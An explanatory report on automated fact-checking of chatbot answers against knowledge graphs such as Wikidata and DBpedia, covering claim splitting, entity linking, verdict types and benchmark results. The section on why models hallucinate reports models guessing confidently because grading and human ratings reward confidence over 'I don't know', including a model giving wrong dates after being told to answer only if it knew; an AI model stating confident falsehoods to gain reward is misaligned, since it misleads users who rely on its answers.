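# Checking AI-generated claims against a knowledge graph, and prompting caveats or verification

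## What does it mean to check a model's claims against a knowledge graph?

Checking a language model's claims against a knowledge graph is a form of automated fact-checking. A language model is a program that learns to write text from a large body of examples; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which named relations join entities (people, places, things). A checking program splits the model's answer into single factual statements, looks for each one in the graph, and flags any that conflict with the graph or that the graph doesn't have enough information to decide. The model can then add a caveat, or someone can look further. Computer scientists were already scoring statements against graphs in 2015, well before these chatbots, and the kind of error chatbots make has revived the idea.

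### Why fluent models state falsehoods

That error is usually called hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent output that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". These two conditions are quite different, since an unsupported statement may well be true.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to two stages in the making of a model. In the first, pretraining, the model fits itself to the statistics of a huge collection of text. It learns spelling because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, and unless the text gave the date often enough, nothing distinguishes it from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the model's errors by relating writing to the task of sorting true statements from an equal number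 of random false ones. Any language model can do this sorting by accepting the statements to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. Its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus two correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. With no pattern to go on, sorting is close to coin-flipping, so nearly every date the model writes will be wrong. The analysis also implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

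A model could avoid all of this by answering "I don't know", and the second stage, post-training, should teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the argument in *Nature* in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

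Developers also often train models on people's ratings of answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than an honest "not sure".

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result, a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would fail too, whereas Kalai and colleagues treat such a model as error-free. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a model can avoid falsehoods by answering fewer questions.

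Leading models differ enormously in how far they pay that price. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a test of factual recall described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its "hallucination rate" starts from the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share of them on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none:

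hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The figures below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (both Artificial Analysis, 2026). "Effort" is the setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Month of report (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | max | November | 59% |
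| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | max | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | max | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | max | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | October | 4% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which tops the test overall, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which implies that Fable answers about 12% of all the questions wrongly. That is 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it did not get right, or a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly (58%) but also gives fewer wrong answers, since its low hallucination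 rate works out to fewer than five per hundred questions.

The hallucination rate doesn't fall steadily either. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but two months later the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. Google's move from Argon to Carbon raised accuracy by ten points and the hallucination rate by seven. The September figures need some care because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and rewriting faulty ones. The revision barely changed GPT-6 Astra's rate, which was 51% before and 50% after.

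### Graphs, triples and claims

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each of which states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) break a sentence about the actor Leonard Nimoy and his role as Spock in *Star Trek* into five triples, including (Leonard Nimoy, profession, actor), (Leonard Nimoy, played, Spock) and (Star Trek, genre, science fiction). The triples form a graph in which each entity is a point and each relation is a labelled arrow. They connect because the object of one triple can be the subject of another.

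Some graphs also record when a fact was true. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob Dylan's marriage to Sara Lownds, stored with the years 1965 to 1977. Without the years, the triple would appear to confirm a claim that the two are married today.

A claim is one checkable factual statement taken from a longer text, and it is the unit of the model's output that is compared with the graph. A sentence may contain several claims or none. For example, "microwaves are the best kitchen appliance" contains no claim because it is an opinion, which no graph can settle.

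Three public graphs come up again and again in this field:

- **Wikidata** is the structured-data companion of Wikipedia, and volunteers write and maintain it. Nickel and colleagues put it at 18 million entities and 66 million facts in 2015; it has since passed 100 million entities.
- **DBpedia** is the product of software that extracts facts from Wikipedia, largely from the summary boxes beside articles. Its English edition of 2014 had 4.6 million entities and 538 million facts.
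- **Data Commons**, a Google project, gathers public statistics from bodies such as census bureaus and the United Nations, which makes it suited to claims about numbers. Google counted more than 240 billion data points in it in 2024.

These totals are hard to compare. In the figures from Nickel and colleagues, DBpedia had about eight times as many facts as Wikidata but only a quarter as many entities. A graph's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it holds the fact a checker needs. Companies also keep private graphs, and Weikum and colleagues estimated that the largest had ten to a hundred times as many entities as the public ones.

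### Three verdicts, and what a missing fact means

Comparing a claim with a graph can end in one of three verdicts.

*Supported* means that the graph confirms the claim. If a model writes that Leonard Nimoy played Spock, the Nimoy graph has that triple.

*Contradicted* means that the graph conflicts with the claim. For example, the graph entry (Nicolas Chopin, date of birth, 15 April 1771) would contradict a model's claim that Nicolas Chopin, the composer's father, was born in 1780.

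*Not found* means that the graph contains nothing that supports or contradicts the claim. If a model writes that Nimoy starred in *Star Wars*, the claim counts as *not found* because the Nimoy graph has no triple that states it or rules it out.

Papers use different labels for these verdicts. For instance, *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations* (Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, 2026) uses "unsupported" for roughly what this report calls *contradicted*, and "unverifiable" for *not found*. A claim with either verdict is flagged, and a flag on a true claim is a false alarm.

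A typical triple states only what is the case, so it can contradict a claim only in combination with a further rule. The conflict over Chopin's birth depends on the rule that a person has only one date of birth. No such rule applies to acting roles, so any number of triples about Nimoy's other films would leave the *Star Wars* claim undecided. Weikum and colleagues list several kinds of rule that graphs can contain, including that each Grammy category has exactly one winner a year and that any person who wins a Grammy must be a musician. A record of Jeff Bezos winning a Grammy would break the second rule, since the graph lists him as a businessperson and founder with no connection to music. They conclude only that the record is *likely* an error. The graph may instead be missing a triple about Bezos's musical career.

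The two standard ways to treat a fact missing from the graph are to count it as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption). The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but large general graphs are too incomplete for it. Nickel and colleagues report that 71% of the people in Freebase, a large general graph, had no place of birth recorded, although Freebase's own rules made that entry mandatory. If a model correctly stated the birthplaces of 100 of those people chosen at random, a closed-world checker would wrongly call about 71 of the statements false, while an open-world checker would correctly return *not found* for them.

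The local closed-world assumption is a compromise that Nickel and colleagues describe as common in training statistical models on graphs. If the graph has at least one value for a given subject and relation, the checker assumes the list of values is complete. If it has none, the checker leaves the claim undecided. This works well for birth dates but badly for film casts, because graphs sometimes list only the main actors, and the checker would then mark a true claim about a minor role as contradicted.

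A "not found" result may mean that the model invented something, or equally that nobody has entered the fact in the graph yet.

### Before or after the answer, and against which graph

A system can use a knowledge graph before or after the model writes its answer. In retrieval, the system looks up relevant facts in the graph and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them. In checking, the system compares the model's finished claims with the graph.

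Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose illustrate the difference with the question of what a microwave oven is for. An unaided model's answer lists reheating food, cooking simple meals and charging electronic devices. An answer written only from retrieved facts lists just reheating food, the only use retrieved from the graph. Checking afterwards keeps a fuller answer but removes or corrects the claim about charging devices. The three answers are invented, so they explain the trade-off but don't show how often it occurs.

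Retrieval limits the answer to what the graph contains, and the model can still garble a fact while rephrasing it. Checking the answer afterward lets the model use everything it learned in training, and it works even on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But checking also needs the graph to contain the relevant fact, and each claim requires another search of a very large graph. A system can use both methods, retrieving first and checking later.

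The other choice is where the graph comes from. An outside graph such as Wikidata exists independently of the conversation, so a system can use it to check whether a claim is true, within the limits of what Wikidata records. A system can also build a small graph from a document the user supplied, such as a contract or a medical record, and check whether the model's summary is faithful to it. Researchers call an error an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the supplied source, and an extrinsic hallucination if it adds something the source doesn't contain.

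The verdict on a claim can depend on the graph. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* names the right author and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", a detail absent from the reference text. The detail is *not found* when checked against a graph of that text, but it might be *supported* by an outside graph with a good entry on the novel. If a user's document contains a mistake and the model repeats it, a graph built from the document will support the claim. That is the right result if the task is to summarize a contract, but the wrong one if it is to answer a question about history.

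### Caveats, calibration and further verification

One of two broad ways to handle a flagged claim is to add a caveat, wording that tells the reader the claim is uncertain or unchecked, such as "I could not confirm this date" or simply "probably". Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose propose warning the user about claims the graph cannot decide, and correcting a claim only where the graph supplies a fact to correct it with.

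How reliable a caveat is depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model makes 100 statements and says it is 80% sure of each. If about 80 are true, the model is well calibrated. If only 60 are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 95 are true, it is underconfident, and its caveats discourage readers from using statements they could have relied on. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always says it is 50% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its caveats don't help readers tell true statements from false ones.

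There is some reason to expect that models could do better than that. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they have some usable signal of their own uncertainty. Expressing that uncertainty in an ordinary paragraph is harder, because test scoring and human raters have both rewarded confidence.

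The other response is to verify the claim further by checking a second graph, searching the web, or asking someone who knows the subject. Unlike a caveat, this can settle the claim, but it takes time or computing for every flag, including false alarms.

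## How does a system compare a sentence with a graph?

A language model writes sentences and a graph contains triples, so a checking program has to make the two comparable. It splits the answer into claims, matches the names in each claim to entries in the graph, fetches the triples attached to those entries, selects the relevant ones, compares them with the claim and gives a verdict. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) points out that older graph checkers often assumed a single fact whose entities were already in the graph. Those checkers could skip the early steps, which a chatbot's answer requires.

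Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting (KGR) was one of the first systems to take a chatbot's answer through the whole sequence. "Retrofitting" means correcting the draft afterwards. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, illustrate it with a question about the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. ChatGPT's draft correctly names the father as Nicolas Chopin and adds that "he was born on June 17, 1771". Wikidata has 15 April 1771. A system that looked up only the names in the question would find Frédéric's entry, but the date is in his father's. KGR works from the draft, so it can look up both names. A language model carries out the steps, guided by a few worked examples in its instructions.

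### Splitting the answer into claims

KGR's model extracts two claims from the Chopin draft, that Nicolas was Frédéric's father and that Nicolas was born on 17 June 1771. To write the second claim, the model has to replace "he" with one of the two names in the draft. If it left the pronoun in place, the program would have no name to look up, and if it chose Frédéric, the program would check a claim that ChatGPT never made. Guan and colleagues list leftover pronouns among the faults they found at this step.

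Newer models resolve most pronouns. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) used Qwen3.5 to split two sets of answers into claims and had two models judge the results. In short biographies, 97–98% of the claims stood on their own, meaning that they contained no reference such as "he" or "the study" that the original text could have clarified. The figure was 94–95% for longer answers on subjects such as psychology and virology, so a program could not confidently look up roughly one in twenty of those claims.

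Splitting can also add or lose facts. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports faults in only 2.4% of 6,014 triples that a model extracted from its evidence, and most of the faulty triples stated something related to the evidence but not in it. That figure doesn't count facts the model missed. In a small sample from *FLEEK* (Fatahi Bayat, Qian and colleagues, 2023), a fact-checking tool built on GPT-3, extraction caused about half of the errors, partly because it missed triples. Omissions are hard to notice later because a claim that the program never extracts gets no verdict and therefore no flag.

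### Facts with more than three parts

A triple can hold Nicolas Chopin's birth date, but not all of "Taylor Swift moved to Nashville at the age of 14", an example from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues. The sentence connects a person, a place and an age, and a triple can connect only two of them. Splitting it into (Taylor Swift, moved to, Nashville) and (Taylor Swift, moved at age, 14) loses the connection between the place and the age. If she had moved to Boston at 14 and to Nashville at 20, both triples would still be true, but the sentence would be false.

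Extended triples repair this by giving the event an identifier of its own:

(Taylor Swift; moved; move_ID; place; Nashville)
(Taylor Swift; moved; move_ID; age; 14)

The shared identifier shows that both lines describe the same move. A program can then look for the city Swift moved to at 14 and ignore any other city she has lived in.

TriQua solves the same problem with qualifiers, which are labelled details attached to an ordinary triple. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." The base triple is (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. A program restricted to plain triples has to write something like ("France's population of 64.5 million", recorded in, 2026), and a graph is unlikely to have an entry for that subject.

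Qualifiers also allow partial credit. TriQua counts the base triple as one unit and each qualifier as another, removes duplicates, and computes:

TriQuaScore = supported units ÷ all units

If the model gets only the year wrong, the sentence about France scores two out of three, instead of the zero it would get from a checker that treats it as a single claim. The program can also mark just the year as wrong.

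This need is common. In the biographies, 1,568 of the 3,565 facts (44%) had at least one qualifier, as did 39% of the facts in the longer answers. The model judges found a misused qualifier in only 1–2% of those facts, though the two agreed only moderately on which ones.

Checking finer detail makes a system stricter, since every extra part is another chance to reject a claim. When Liu and colleagues tested short claims with the evidence supplied, checking each claim whole did better than splitting it. The gap was small with the largest Qwen model (an F1 score of 86.2 against 85.9, where F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds) and larger with a smaller one (87.6 against 83.5). They then examined 50 claims that TriQua had rejected but both the whole-claim check and the reference label had accepted. TriQua was too strict in 20 cases,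 but in 23 the claim was flawed or badly worded, so some of the strictness was justified.

Liu and colleagues compare their facts with text. To check qualifiers against a graph instead, a program needs the graph to hold the same details in a usable form. Wikidata attaches qualifiers to its own statements, so it can record a place of residence with a start date. To confirm "at the age of 14", the program would still have to subtract the date of birth from the start date, because a search for the number 14 would find nothing.

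### Linking names to entries

The program now has to find the two Chopins in Wikidata, where Frédéric's identifier is Q1268. It must decide which names to look up, then choose the right entry for each.

KGR was poor at choosing which entities to look up. On Mintaka, a set of complex questions, fewer than half of the entities it picked were ones the check needed (precision 0.45), and it missed 40% of the needed ones (recall 0.60). Guan and colleagues found that the model picked up common words such as "films" or "apple", which bring in many useless triples. Two conventional programs did worse, with precision and recall of 0.36 and 0.34 for Wikifier and 0.32 and 0.56 for spaCy. Pooling all three methods raised recall to 0.74 but cut precision to 0.30.

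The program also has to choose the right entry in the graph. If the extracted claim read only "Chopin was born on June 17, 1771", the program would link the surname to the composer, who was born in 1810, and return *contradicted*. That verdict would be right, but a correction based on it would give the son's birth date for the father. If ChatGPT had written the father's true birth date, the same wrong link would have made the program flag a correct claim.

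Programs are much better at linking a name to the right entry in the graph. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) estimates that 91.5% of the 11,184 links in a collection of biomedical abstracts were right, give or take 4.7 points, based on expert checks of 2,749 of them. A link counted as wrong if it went to a general entry when a more specific one existed. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), manual checks found 98 of 100 links correct when the mention and the entry had the same name, and 91 of 100 when the mention was an alias. These figures can't be compared with KGR's 0.45 and 0.60, because they measure only the choice of entry once the program has a name. A claim that names two entities needs both links to be right, so if each link is right 91.5% of the time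 and errors are independent, both will be right about 84% of the time.

*Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) reports that language models still sometimes choose an entry that is broader or narrower than the right one, or choose none even though the right one is among the candidates. Wrongly deciding that no entry exists was also a prominent error in *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), a study of names in historical documents. A checker that makes this mistake will label a claim *not found* even if the graph supports or contradicts it. Duplicate entries can have the same effect. Wikidata has one entry for the Greek god Apollo as "Apollo" and another as "Phoebus", so a program that links to one will miss any fact recorded only under the other.

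### Fetching triples and selecting the relevant ones

Once it has an entry for Nicolas Chopin, KGR fetches the triples around it. Only one matters for the birth date, but a famous person's entry can have hundreds. A 2023 model couldn't reliably read that many at once, so KGR divides the triples into chunks and has the model pick the useful ones from each. Guan and colleagues tried different settings on 50 questions. With smaller chunks, the model selected more of the relevant triples but also more irrelevant ones. Fetching more triples had the same effect. Triple selection and entity detection together caused most of KGR's failures.

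The same relation may also be worded differently in the question, the draft and the graph. The question about Chopin's father uses "birthday", the draft has "was born on", and the relation in Wikidata is "date of birth". A language model reading the triples can usually match these, but a program that writes a formal query needs the exact relation. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) first uses an exact keyword search. If that fails, it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and takes the Wikidata term whose embedding is closest. The closest relation may still be wrong. For instance, a date of baptism is close in meaning to a date of birth but often falls some days later. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, about one in nine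 merges of differently worded relations was a mistake.

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *KEA Explain*, use embeddings to select whole triples. They write each triple as a short sentence and, for each claim, choose the graph triple *t* with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings (*E*) point in the same direction:

similarity(*t*, claim) = (*E*ₜ · *E*claim) ÷ (|*E*ₜ| × |*E*claim|)

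This takes less computation than having a language model read every triple. But the formula always selects a triple, even when the graph has nothing relevant. If Wikidata had no birth date for Nicolas Chopin, the closest triple might be his date of death, and the program would then compare a birth date with a death date.

### Four ways to compare a claim with a triple

Once the program has retrieved the right triple, it has to convert the claim's date and the graph's date into the same format. Wikidata's date is a string that begins "1771-04-15", so a letter-by-letter comparison would reject "April 15, 1771" as well as the false date in June. The program also has to allow for differences in precision. The claim "born in 1771" agrees with the stored date and should be marked *supported*. If the graph had only the year and the claim gave a full date in that year, the year would match but the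 day would be *not found*. FLEEK reduces such mismatches by first identifying what kind of answer it needs, so it searches for the year of birth when the claim gives only a year.

The most direct comparison is an exact query. A program writes a query in SPARQL, the language used for graphs such as Wikidata, to retrieve the date of birth in Nicolas Chopin's entry, then checks whether it equals the claimed date. The result is repeatable and anyone can inspect the query. However, a single wrong identifier makes the result unusable, and an empty result may mean either that the fact is missing or that the query was faulty. Guan and colleagues avoided such queries in 2023 because the method needed a lot of training data and models struggled to write valid ones. Models now write them routinely, and researchers are working on catching the bad ones. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026), a model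 answers questions by writing SPARQL, and a program tests each answer against an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of entity in a graph and how they can relate. A failed test flags the answer and triggers one retry. Such a test could catch a query that returned a town instead of a birth date, but not one that returned the wrong date.

Textual entailment is less sensitive to wording. An entailment model takes two pieces of text and estimates whether one follows from the other. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn an answer into triples, then runs each triple, together with a source document, through an entailment model. It flags the whole answer if any triple's probability of inconsistency is above 0.5. This raised balanced accuracy by an average of 6.2 points over giving the same entailment model the undivided answer. (Balanced accuracy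 is the average of the share of faulty answers flagged and the share of sound answers passed.) The gain almost disappeared on summaries averaging 18 words, which contain few facts to separate.

GraphEval compares triples with a document, but the same method works on graph triples written out as sentences. It flags an answer if even one triple fails, so longer answers are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the entailment model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each true triple, an accurate answer with ten triples would have a 40% chance of being flagged.

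Many entailment models can return three results (entailment, contradiction and neutral), which correspond to *supported*, *contradicted* and *not found*. GraphEval's single probability merges the last two. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested a three-way judge on 7,479 triples from Wikipedia, and it accepted 91.5% of them. When the researchers replaced the object with one from another entity's triple, much like giving Nicolas Chopin another person's birthday, the judge accepted only 2.2%. Random swaps are probably easier to catch than a model's own nearly correct claims. The judge also read triples quite literally. One set described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but the judge returned "neutral" on whether it was a branch line because no triple stated that.

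KEA Explain compares whole graphs. It builds one from the model's answer and another from the matching Wikidata triples, supplemented by descriptions from Wikidata and Wikipedia. It then gives labels with similar meanings a common label, so that "Paris" and "capital of France" count as the same thing. This could hide errors in dates, since two different days in 1771 might get the same label.

The comparison itself uses a method called the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, and the Chopin draft is small enough to work through by hand if the names of the relations are left out. The draft becomes a chain of three points: Frédéric, Nicolas, 17 June. The Wikidata chain differs only in its last point, 15 April. The program counts the matching labels, then extends each point's label with the labels of its neighbours and counts again, for five rounds:

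- At the start, Frédéric and Nicolas match, which makes two.
- After one round only Frédéric matches, because Nicolas's label now includes a date.
- After two rounds nothing matches, because the difference has spread along the chain.

The total is three matches. A chain compared with itself would score 18 (three points, counted six times), so the similarity is 3 ÷ 18, or 0.17. In its general-knowledge test, KEA Explain flagged anything below 0.3, so it would flag this answer.

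Suppose ChatGPT had given the right date, but Wikidata had no birth date for Nicolas, so its chain stopped at his name. There would again be three matches. The shorter chain scores 12 against itself, so the similarity would be 3 ÷ √(18 × 12), or about 0.20, and KEA Explain would flag a true answer. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a claim that conflicts with Wikidata from one that is missing from it.

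The published results fit this. Haskins and Adams tested the system on biographies written by GPT-3. It caught 98.4% of the false sentences, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.523, which implies that it passed about 6% of the true ones. They suspect that the false alarms come from obscure entities that they could not retrieve from Wikidata. After flagging an answer, the system does look for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third. This is how it would find the two birth dates and explain the conflict to a reader.

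Finally, a language model can check the claim against the graph. KGR gives its model each claim with the selected triples, and the model writes an assessment and suggests a revision. This method easily handles different date formats and differently worded relations, and Guan and colleagues found this step more reliable than entity detection or triple selection. However, the model may rely on its own memory instead of the triples. In KGR the same model writes and checks the draft, so if it wrote 17 June from memory, it still has that memory when it reads 15 April in the triples.

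KGR uses the verdicts to rewrite the draft, and it can then repeat the whole cycle. For example, one question was which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. The draft answer was that Shevelev died in Moscow, the capital of the Central Federal District. In the first round, KGR changed Moscow to Rome but kept the Russian district, and in the second it changed the district to Lazio. In tests on such multi-step questions, KGR made most of its corrections in the first round.

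### How well KGR worked

Guan and colleagues tested KGR on 50 questions from each of three datasets, using Wikidata as the graph and models that are long obsolete. Answers in Simple Question require one fact each, those in Mintaka require some reasoning, and those in HotpotQA require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scores below are ChatGPT's F1 scores out of 100, which here measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

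| Method | Simple Question | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 28.9 | 56.1 | 31.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no lookup | 11.8 | 59.3 | 34.3 |
| Correction from web pages (CRITIC) | 14.3 | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Graph lookup from the question only | 60.2 | 54.6 | 38.1 |
| KGR | 60.7 | 60.8 | 39.2 |

Almost all of the gain on Simple Question, from 28.9 to 60.7, came from having the graph rather than from checking, since looking up the question's entities before answering did just as well. Checking should help more when the deciding fact is missing from the question, as with Chopin's father, and on Mintaka KGR did beat the question-only lookup by six points, though it beat plain step-by-step reasoning by only 1.5. With 50 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of up to about seven points, so neither gap is firm evidence.

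The same caution applies to the lead of CRITIC, the web-based system, on HotpotQA. With text-davinci-003, another model of the period, KGR scored higher than CRITIC (47.2 to 38.9). All of these scores measure the final answers, and Guan and colleagues did not report how often KGR's verdicts on individual claims were right.

### What later systems changed

Later work has concentrated on the steps where KGR was weakest. For linking, *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) uses fast conventional programs for easy names and a language model only for ambiguous ones. A conventional program might link "Nicolas Chopin", while a bare "Chopin" would go to the language model.

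*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) fetches and selects triples through a guided search instead of in a single batch. The system finds the claim's entities in Wikidata and retrieves the triples in which each one is the subject or the object. A language model ranks the relations and keeps the best four, and the search continues from the entities they lead to, for up to four steps. It could therefore get from the composer to his father, and from there to the date, even if the claim never named Nicolas. By the paper's formula, the graph search takes up to 16 queries and 21 model calls for one claim, or 160 queries and 210 calls for an answer containing ten claims.

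Their system can also search the web if it finds too little evidence in the graph, which KGR could not do. On FEVER, a set of claims written from Wikipedia, balanced accuracy was 72.3% with the graph alone, 79.6% with the web alone and 91.9% with the full system. The system's main remaining problem on FEVER was stopping too early, since 65% of its mistakes were verdicts given from the first batch of triples.

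## How often is the verdict right when the graph holds the evidence?

To measure how well a program compares claims with triples, researchers need claims that the graph holds enough evidence to decide, because otherwise a wrong verdict might come from a gap in the graph. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) built *FactKG*, a large collection of such claims from DBpedia, and later researchers have tested many kinds of checker on it.

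### Claims drawn from DBpedia

FactKG has 108,675 claims, each with the DBpedia entities it mentions, the triples around those entities, and a label, "supported" or "refuted". The test set has 9,041 claims. *FactGenius* (Gautam and Pop, 2024) counts 4,398 of them as supported, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be right 51% of the time. Some claims are in formal prose and others imitate speech, such as "Well, The celestial body known as 1097 Vicia has a mass of 4.1kg."

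The claims fall into five types:

- **One-hop** claims need a single triple. Momii, Takiguchi and Ariki (2023) give the example of (AIDAStella, Builder, Meyer Werft), which supports the claim that the Meyer Werft shipyard built that cruise ship.
- **Conjunction** claims join several facts, for instance that Meyer Werft built the ship and AIDA Cruises operates it.
- **Existence** claims state only that an entity has some relation, as in "Mo Courtney had a religion".
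- **Multi-hop** claims leave out a link. To check that the ship came from a yard in Papenburg, a program has to get from the ship to Meyer Werft, which the claim doesn't name, and from there to the town.
- **Negation** claims add "not" or "never". "Meyer Werft did not build AIDAstella" needs the same triple as the original claim, but the right verdict is the opposite one.

### Text models and graph networks

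*Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) compared three kinds of program on the full test set. The simplest used 29 hand-made measurements of each claim and its triples, such as how many triples there were and how many of the claim's entities appeared in them. It was right on 66.5% of claims. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that reads text but doesn't write it, does almost as well without the graph, getting 65.2% when trained on the claims alone, according to *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). On negation, the measurement-based program was right only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, probably because a claim and its negation produce nearly the same measurements but have opposite labels.

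Graph neural networks seem better suited to the job because they work directly on the graph's structure. They give each entity an embedding and update it several times with information from neighbouring entities. They then pool the results into a summary of the graph and combine it with an embedding of the claim. The two versions that Upadhyay and colleagues tried reached about 70% accuracy overall and about 50% on negation.

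The simplest method scored best. The researchers wrote the triples as plain text after the claim and trained BERT on the combined text. This scored 92.7%, close to the 93.5% that Opsahl (2024) reported for the same method in *Fact or Fiction?*. It was right on 98% of existence claims and 92% of negations, but only 80% of multi-hop claims. BERT received only the triples one step from the entities named in the claim, and these may leave out the middle of a longer chain.

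Upadhyay and colleagues suggest two reasons why text-based models do better. First, BERT can compare each word of the claim with each word of each triple, so it can check the builder named in the claim against the builder named in the graph. A graph network blends those details into a summary before comparing it with the claim. Second, graph networks pass information along existing relations, so they have no natural way to represent a missing one. The poor negation scores fit both explanations, but neither has been tested directly.

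BERT can take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which limits how many triples it can read as text. A test claim comes with 52.5 triples on average, and about half of the inputs are too long. The program cuts off the end of these inputs, and the deciding triple may be lost. If this happens during training, BERT gets a claim labelled "supported" without the evidence that supports it, and learns nothing useful from the example.

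To see how much this matters, Upadhyay and colleagues trained BERT on a smaller set of 9,645 claims and varied only the triples that came with them:

| Triples in the training examples | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| All of them, cut at 512 tokens | 52.7% |
| Ten at random | 73.5% |
| Ten at random from the 24 most similar in wording to the claim | 75.0% |
| The ten most similar in wording to the claim | 77.5% |
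| Ten chosen with help from GPT-4.1-mini | 78.9% |

Most of the gain came from shortening the list, and careful selection added only about five points. Ten random triples did surprisingly well, given that a random ten out of fifty would include the deciding triple only one time in five. Shorter inputs may be easier to learn from. BERT reached its 92.7% with about half of its inputs truncated, after training on nine times as many claims, so truncation seems to do the most harm when training examples are scarce.

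### Language models with and without the triples

Larger language models can process fifty triples uncut, and they may have learned the answer in training. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore tested two OpenAI models on 300 claims, first without the triples and then with them. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 71.7% to 84.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 74.7% to 84.0%. With only 300 claims, the scores with triples are uncertain by four or five points either way. The sample also has a larger share of the difficult claim types than the full test set, so these scores aren't directly comparable with BERT's 92.7%.

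The triples corrected 49 of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts but made 21 correct ones wrong. Its score on multi-hop claims stayed at 73.0%. Existence claims improved most, from 65.7% to 88.6%, although part of that gain came from changing the question from whether a claim is true to whether DBpedia records it, which is what the benchmark scores. For example, the model accepted from memory that the artist Keith Haring "had a predecessor", taking this to mean an artistic influence. DBpedia's "predecessor" relation is meant for things like holders of an office, and Haring's entry has none, so the benchmark labels the claim "refuted".

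GPT-4.1-mini also rejected true claims far more often than it accepted false ones. With the triples, it caught 94% of the refuted claims but accepted only 70% of the supported ones. The instructions allowed only two verdicts, and a model that overlooks the deciding triple in a list of several dozen will tend to answer "refuted".

This imbalance would matter more in ordinary use, where most claims are true. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims and 900 are true. A checker with the same error rates would flag about 94 of the 100 false claims and 271 of the 900 true ones. Nearly three out of four flags would be false alarms, even though the graph held the evidence for every claim.

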